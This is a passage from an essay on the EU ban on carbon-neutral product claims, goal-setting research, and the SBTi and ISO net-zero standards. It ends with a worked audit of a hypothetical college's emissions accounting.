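| Buys credits and advertises neutrality, as before the ban | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Makes cuts and advertises them | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Stops buying credits and says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps buying credits but says only that it funds projects | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The ban nearly doubles the benefit in the second row and removes it in the third. In the last row the benefit stays the same, but customers are no longer told that the product has no impact. A company is more likely to choose the option in the second row if customers will reward a modest, true claim, such as "30% lower emissions than in 2025", almost as much as they rewarded the claim of no impact.

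So far the evidence is mostly of companies changing their wording. Delta replaced a claim about the present with one about 2050. The four companies in the British rulings variously withdrew advertisements, reviewed their marketing or improved the explanations on their websites. ClimatePartner, which sells climate services to companies, now tells customers that they can't call products carbon neutral solely because they finance climate projects. None of these changes required anyone to burn less fuel. Some companies may also move their claims from products to the whole business, where the EU's rules are looser. *Misleading Environmental Claims in the EU Energy Sector* (2026), a study for the European consumer organisation BEUC, found gas and electricity suppliers making both product and company-wide claims while relying heavily on offsets.

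Silence is harder to interpret, because a company that stops talking about the climate may have stopped acting or only stopped advertising. There is no direct evidence yet that the ban has led companies to cut emissions, since it has been in force for little more than two months and companies report emissions once a year. Emissions fell at companies that gave up offsetting after the 2023 forest scandal, which is encouraging, but those companies were reacting to the credits' damaged reputation rather than to a ban on claims. A better test would compare companies that sell mainly to European consumers with similar ones that sell elsewhere, tracking their fuel use and credit purchases from before September 2026.

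## Setting, repairing or dropping a target

An organisation that can no longer advertise carbon neutrality still has to decide what to aim for. In many psychological tests, a clear target has usually worked better than giving people no number and asking them to do their best.

### Whether to have a number at all

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed goal-setting theory, reported in a 2002 summary of 35 years of research that people with specific, difficult goals outperformed people told to do their best by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. The average person with a specific, difficult goal therefore did better than 66–79% of those told to do their best. Latham also co-wrote a 1975 field study of lorry drivers for an American timber business, who had been loading about 60% of the legal weight limit. Managers asked them to aim for 94%, with no extra pay, and loads rose to around 90% within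 a few months.

Difficult goals can also backfire when the work is unfamiliar. In a 1989 experiment, trainees learning an air traffic control simulation did worse if they received a performance target early, probably because watching their score distracted them from learning. Locke and Latham accept this and recommend learning goals for such work. A university that has never replaced a gas heating system could first aim to find out, within a year, which buildings it can convert and at what cost.

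In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), the management scholar Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues argued that researchers had oversold the benefits of setting goals. They said goals can narrow people's attention, encourage risk-taking and cheating, and weaken interest in the work itself. In one of their cases, the American retailer Sears gave its car repair staff a sales goal of $147 an hour, and staff overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Locke and Latham replied that the critics relied on anecdotes, and that the known problems came from setting goals badly.

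Most goal-setting experiments measure success by the number in the goal, so they provide good evidence that targets raise that number but little evidence of what people neglected. The weight of a lorry's load is hard to fake and close to what the timber business wanted, whereas sales per hour are easy to raise at the customer's expense.

A crude proxy is better than none if the cheapest ways of improving it also advance the goal, and if the things it leaves out are unlikely to get much worse. "Number of buildings heated by gas" is crude because it counts a cottage and a hospital equally. But the cheapest way to lower it is to convert a small building, which helps a little, whereas net emissions can be lowered most cheaply by buying a credit, which may not help at all.

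*Improving the Credibility of Corporate Sustainability Metrics* suggests asking, before choosing a measure, whether the action would still work if circumstances changed and whether another analyst using a different accepted method would get a similar figure. New LED lighting passes both tests, so an organisation can set a target for the energy saved. If the answers are mixed, the paper recommends counting actions, such as buildings converted, or reporting results with their limits. If both answers are no, as they often are for carbon offsets, it may be best to publish no figure until the evidence improves.

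An organisation could use that last option as an excuse. *Net zero aligned organizations* (2026), a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), doesn't let organisations use incomplete data as a reason to delay cuts. They must take actions likely to reduce emissions while they improve their measurements.

### Two new net-zero standards

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) adopted a new version of its corporate standard in May 2026. According to SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026), the new version takes effect on 31 January 2027, and companies may still submit targets under the old rules for a year after that. The new version puts more weight on five-year targets and makes a long-term net-zero target optional.

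ISO's standard will also cover universities and public bodies. ISO (2026) opened a 12-week consultation on the draft in June, and voting by its national members closed on 9 September. The text can change before publication.

Both standards deal with several of the faults that let an organisation reach zero without cutting much, but each leaves room for new ones.

### Keeping the lines separate

The simplest repair is to report gross emissions, certificates and credits on separate lines, rather than subtracting the certificates and credits from the emissions. Anyone can then see whether the organisation is burning less fuel. However, three figures are harder to explain than one, and a press office can still choose to publicise the most flattering.

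Neither SBTi (2026) nor ISO's draft lets a company use credits to meet an emissions reduction target. SBTi (2026) requires companies to calculate a "physical" inventory, using the location-based method for electricity, and to report certificates and similar purchases separately. ISO's draft also requires the location-based figure. But both let organisations use certificates to meet interim targets for low-carbon electricity, so buying certificates can still help an organisation reach a target even though it no longer lowers reported emissions.

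Even with separate lines, an organisation can lower its gross emissions by selling a plant, which moves the plant's emissions outside its boundary. SBTi's rules require a company to recalculate its base-year emissions if changes such as sales and outsourcing alter the total for any scope by 5% or more. The threshold applies to the changes combined, so a company can't avoid it by selling small plants one at a time within a target period. ISO's draft requires organisations to re-examine their inventory after a significant change, but leaves them to write their own recalculation policy.

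### Targets for concrete changes

NewClimate Institute, a climate policy think tank, proposes adding targets for the changes each industry has to make. A carmaker could set a target for the share of its sales that are zero-emission vehicles, and a clothing company could set one for electrifying its suppliers' factories. For car, technology, fashion and food companies, the institute finds that five indicators or fewer could often cover most Scope 3 emissions. These targets can show progress that spending-based emissions estimates would miss. They are also fairer to a growing maker of electric cars, whose own emissions may rise while it takes sales from makers of petrol cars.

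For a university, the equivalent might be the share of its heat that comes from electricity. Suppose a campus uses 10,000 megawatt-hours of heat a year, 2,000 from electricity and 8,000 from gas, so the share is 20%. It then adds buildings that use another 6,000, all from electricity. The share rises to 8,000 ÷ 16,000, or 50%, but the campus burns as much gas as before. A target for the share therefore needs a second target for the amount of gas burned.

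Companies can also game these targets by exploiting how terms are defined. NewClimate Institute acknowledges that terms such as "near-zero emission steel" would first need agreed definitions, and that one set of indicators may not fit companies working in several industries.

SBTi's new standard makes targets of this kind one of several options for Scope 3. A company can instead aim to buy more from suppliers that are "aligned" with net zero. NewClimate Institute's *Input for the update of the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2025) quotes an earlier draft's definition of "aligned", which covered suppliers that had set a suitable target and could show measurable progress. A company could raise the share it buys from aligned suppliers by switching to ones that already qualified, without any supplier changing what it does. If those suppliers' targets are poor proxies, the company's target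 will be too.

NewClimate Institute knows of little evidence that supplier targets work, and warns that so much choice might make it hard for outsiders to compare companies' targets. Under the old standard, the ultra-fast fashion company Shein received the same approval as H&M, although the institute sees large differences in the integrity of their plans. SBTi has removed Scope 3 targets based on emissions per unit of revenue, which a company could meet by raising prices. ISO's draft allows only financial institutions to use such measures.

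### Paying for cuts elsewhere without subtracting them

An organisation can pay for emissions cuts elsewhere and report the payment as a contribution, without subtracting those cuts from its own emissions. If the carbon credits it buys deliver less than promised, it wastes money but doesn't hide any emissions. However, companies may pay less if they can't claim neutrality in return.

SBTi offers voluntary recognition for contributions at three levels. Companies that don't take part must give a reason, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2026). The table applies NewClimate Institute's description of the levels to a company with 10,000 tonnes of continuing emissions, assuming the company can find $4 credits that meet SBTi's quality rules.

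| Level | Emissions covered | Cost if it buys a credit per tonne | Cost if it uses the set carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 1% | $400 | No set price |
| Advanced | 10% | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Leadership | 100% | Not an option | $800,000 |

The top level costs 2,000 times as much as the cheapest way to reach the bottom one, but a customer who sees only that SBTi has recognised a company may not notice the difference. Companies that buy one credit per tonne also still have an incentive to look for cheap credits. NewClimate Institute would rather companies use a carbon price to set a budget and spend it on new technologies, even if nobody can say how many tonnes will result. Companies would then have no reason to exaggerate tonnes, but they would be measured by the amount they spend, which they could inflate by relabelling research they were already funding.

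ISO's draft requires organisations to set aside money for climate action and publish the amount relative to their remaining emissions, but sets no minimum. It also suggests that an organisation could become carbon neutral on its way to net zero, under a separate ISO standard that allows offsetting. The organisation could then claim neutrality by buying credits that the draft would not count as progress towards net zero.

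### Several measures, loosely tied to pay

The surrogation experiments suggest that several measures are better than one, but the benefit disappears if a manager averages them into a single score. A department that met its certificate target in full but made no progress on gas would score 50%, so staff could ignore gas, the harder of the two. Setting a minimum for each measure prevents this, though too many minimums leave people unsure what matters most.

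The multitask model gives a reason to keep bonuses small when a measure leaves out valuable work. However, the SBTi standard recommends that companies show how incentives support their plans, and the ISO standard requires senior managers to consider introducing incentives. A bonus for low net emissions is risky, but one for finishing a heating conversion is fairly safe because it is hard to fake the installation of a heat pump. Boards can also judge managers' work as a whole instead of applying a formula, but this favours people who are good at presenting themselves.

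Some measures, such as gas use, should stay out of the incentive scheme so that a reviewer can compare them with the figures that people are rewarded for. The comparison becomes less reliable once staff learn that a bad reading will lead to a tougher target. A reviewer can reduce this problem by choosing some of the measures afterwards, from bills and records that the organisation must keep anyway.

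### Who checks the figures

Neither SBTi nor the bodies that approve targets for it check companies' emissions data. Larger companies must hire an accredited auditor to provide "limited assurance", a lighter review than a full audit, but smaller companies don't have to. In rich countries, a company below the size limits for staff, turnover and assets still counts as larger if its Scope 1 and 2 emissions reach 10,000 tonnes. A company at 10,050 tonnes could therefore avoid this review, and the duty to set Scope 3 targets, by cutting its emissions by 51 tonnes.

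ISO announced its draft as the first "independently verifiable" international standard of its kind, but the draft allows an organisation to check its own claims as long as it discloses that it did. This option is reasonable for small organisations that can't afford an auditor, but large ones may use it too.

An outside audit of a company's emissions can have the same weaknesses as an audit of carbon credits. It would help if the board chose the auditor, changed firms every few years and asked which of the reported improvements would have happened anyway.

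### Review dates and missed targets

A fixed review date gives an organisation a chance to replace a bad measure before people have built careers on it, but also a chance to swap a demanding target for an easier one.

Under SBTi's rules, each five-year target starts from the company's most recent emissions. This keeps the base year accurate, but the company may not have to make up for past failures. Suppose a company emits 100,000 tonnes a year in 2025 and plans to cut steadily to zero by 2050, emitting 1.25 million tonnes in total. If it cuts nothing before 2030 and then cuts steadily from 100,000 tonnes to zero by 2050, it must cut faster than it first planned, but it will still emit 1.5 million tonnes. SBTi's new assessment at the end of each target period should at least make the failure public.

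ISO's draft deals with this better for Scope 1. An organisation gets a budget for its cumulative emissions, and if it misses a target, it has to show how it will stay within that budget. The rules for Scopes 2 and 3 are looser. For up to three years, an organisation that misses its Scope 2 or Scope 3 target by up to 25% can keep claiming to be on a net-zero path, with a disclaimer. To qualify, it must have cut emissions in every scope, carried out its plan unless outside factors prevented it, and paid for climate action to address the excess, which can include buying credits.

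The draft measures a shortfall as a percentage of the target level, not of the promised cut. In ISO's example, an organisation promises to reduce its Scope 3 emissions from 150 million tonnes to 120 million and reaches 142 million. It has cut 8 million of the promised 30 million tonnes, or 27%. Under the draft's method, however, it has missed the target by only 18%, because the remaining 22 million tonnes are divided by the target of 120 million.

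### When to repair a target and when to drop it

A company can miss a sound target. In *When net zero targets fail, fix the system, not the frameworks*, Ducoulombier (2026) argues that companies often fall short because low-carbon options are unavailable or too expensive and governments have done too little to change that. Ducoulombier cites an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that only 13% of the 2,000 largest companies are on track for net zero by 2050. That figure is consistent with the argument, but it could also be low because many companies have barely tried.

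If a measure still tracks the goal, an organisation that misses its target should keep the measure and explain the miss. Changing the measure would hide the shortfall. A target that people keep meeting without advancing the goal needs repair, but if the repair would leave almost nothing of the original, it is better to drop the target. This is often the case with carbon neutrality, because removing the credits and certificates leaves only a target for gross emissions.

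People who are about to miss a target have a reason to call it faulty. The organisation should therefore write down in advance what evidence would lead it to drop the target, and let someone whose pay doesn't depend on the answer decide whether that evidence exists.

### A worked audit

A hypothetical college reports net emissions of zero. Its gross emissions are 10,000 tonnes when electricity is counted by the location-based method. Gas heating accounts for 5,000 tonnes, vehicles and refrigerants for 500, and 15,000 megawatt-hours of electricity for 4,500. The college buys certificates for all the electricity and retires 5,500 credits to cover the rest.

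A reviewer first checks which emissions the college counts. The count leaves out a hall of residence that the college transferred to a private company, although the hall still houses the college's students and emits 1,500 tonnes a year from gas heating. It also leaves out flights and commuting, which the reviewer estimates at 2,500 tonnes.

Twelve thousand of the certificates come from a dam that opened in 1962. The other 3,000 come from a solar farm whose developer needed the college's contract to get a loan. At 0.3 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the reviewer rejects the 3,600 tonnes of reduction claimed for the dam and accepts the 900 claimed for the solar farm.

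Finally, the reviewer rejects all 3,000 credits from a wind farm because the farm gets only 2% of its income from selling credits. The other 2,500 come from a forest project, and a comparison with similar forests supports only a fifth of them.

| Check | Tonnes added back | Net emissions |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | – | 0 |
| Boundary: hall of residence | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Boundary: flights and commuting | 2,500 | 4,000 |
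| Certificates from the old dam | 3,600 | 7,600 |
| Wind credits | 3,000 | 10,600 |
| Forest credits | 2,000 | 12,600 |

The final figure is higher than the 10,000 tonnes of gross emissions because the boundary had left out another 4,000. It is also uncertain, since net emissions would be 10,600 tonnes if all the forest credits were real and 13,100 if none were. An error of 30% in the estimate for flights and commuting would move the result by another 750 tonnes, but no plausible correction would bring it near zero.

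The college also says that it has cut gross emissions by 23%, from 13,000 tonnes in 2015 to 10,000. The 2015 figure included 1,500 tonnes from the hall, and without the hall it would have been 11,500. The college uses as much electricity as it did then, but the local grid's emissions have fallen from 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour to 0.3, which accounts for the other 1,500 tonnes of the cut. The college's own boilers and vehicles emit the same amount as in 2015.

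The college drops its claim of neutrality and publishes gross emissions, certificates and credits separately. Its main target now covers the gas burned in every building its students and staff use, whoever owns it. At 0.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour, that is 32,500 megawatt-hours, including the hall. The college aims to cut this by 40%, to 19,500, by 2031, and to get 40% of its heat from electricity by the same date. It will use booking records to track how far its staff fly, but won't set a target for commuting until it has better data.

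The rejected certificates cost $2 each and the credits $6, so dropping them frees $57,000 a year. That is far too little to convert the heating, so the college will have to pay for the conversion from its building budget. It could spend $28,000 on climate projects elsewhere, without subtracting their reductions from its own emissions. That amount matches SBTi's middle level for 14,000 tonnes at the $20 price. The rest could pay for engineers to survey the buildings. The solar contract is worth keeping.

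No bonus depends on any single figure. The trustees choose the auditor and will review the targets in 2029. They also ask for the electricity bills, although nobody has a target for electricity. The table shows why by comparing two ways of replacing 13,000 megawatt-hours of gas heat. It assumes that a heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, and it ignores heat lost in the old boilers.

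| | Heat pumps | Plug-in heaters |
|---|---|---|
| Change in gas burned (megawatt-hours) | −13,000 | −13,000 |
| Change in electricity used (megawatt-hours) | +4,333 | +13,000 |
| Change in emissions (tonnes) | −1,300 | +1,300 |

Plug-in heaters are much cheaper to install, and they would meet both new targets while raising the college's emissions. The problem would show up in the electricity bills within a few months, in time for the trustees to stop it.
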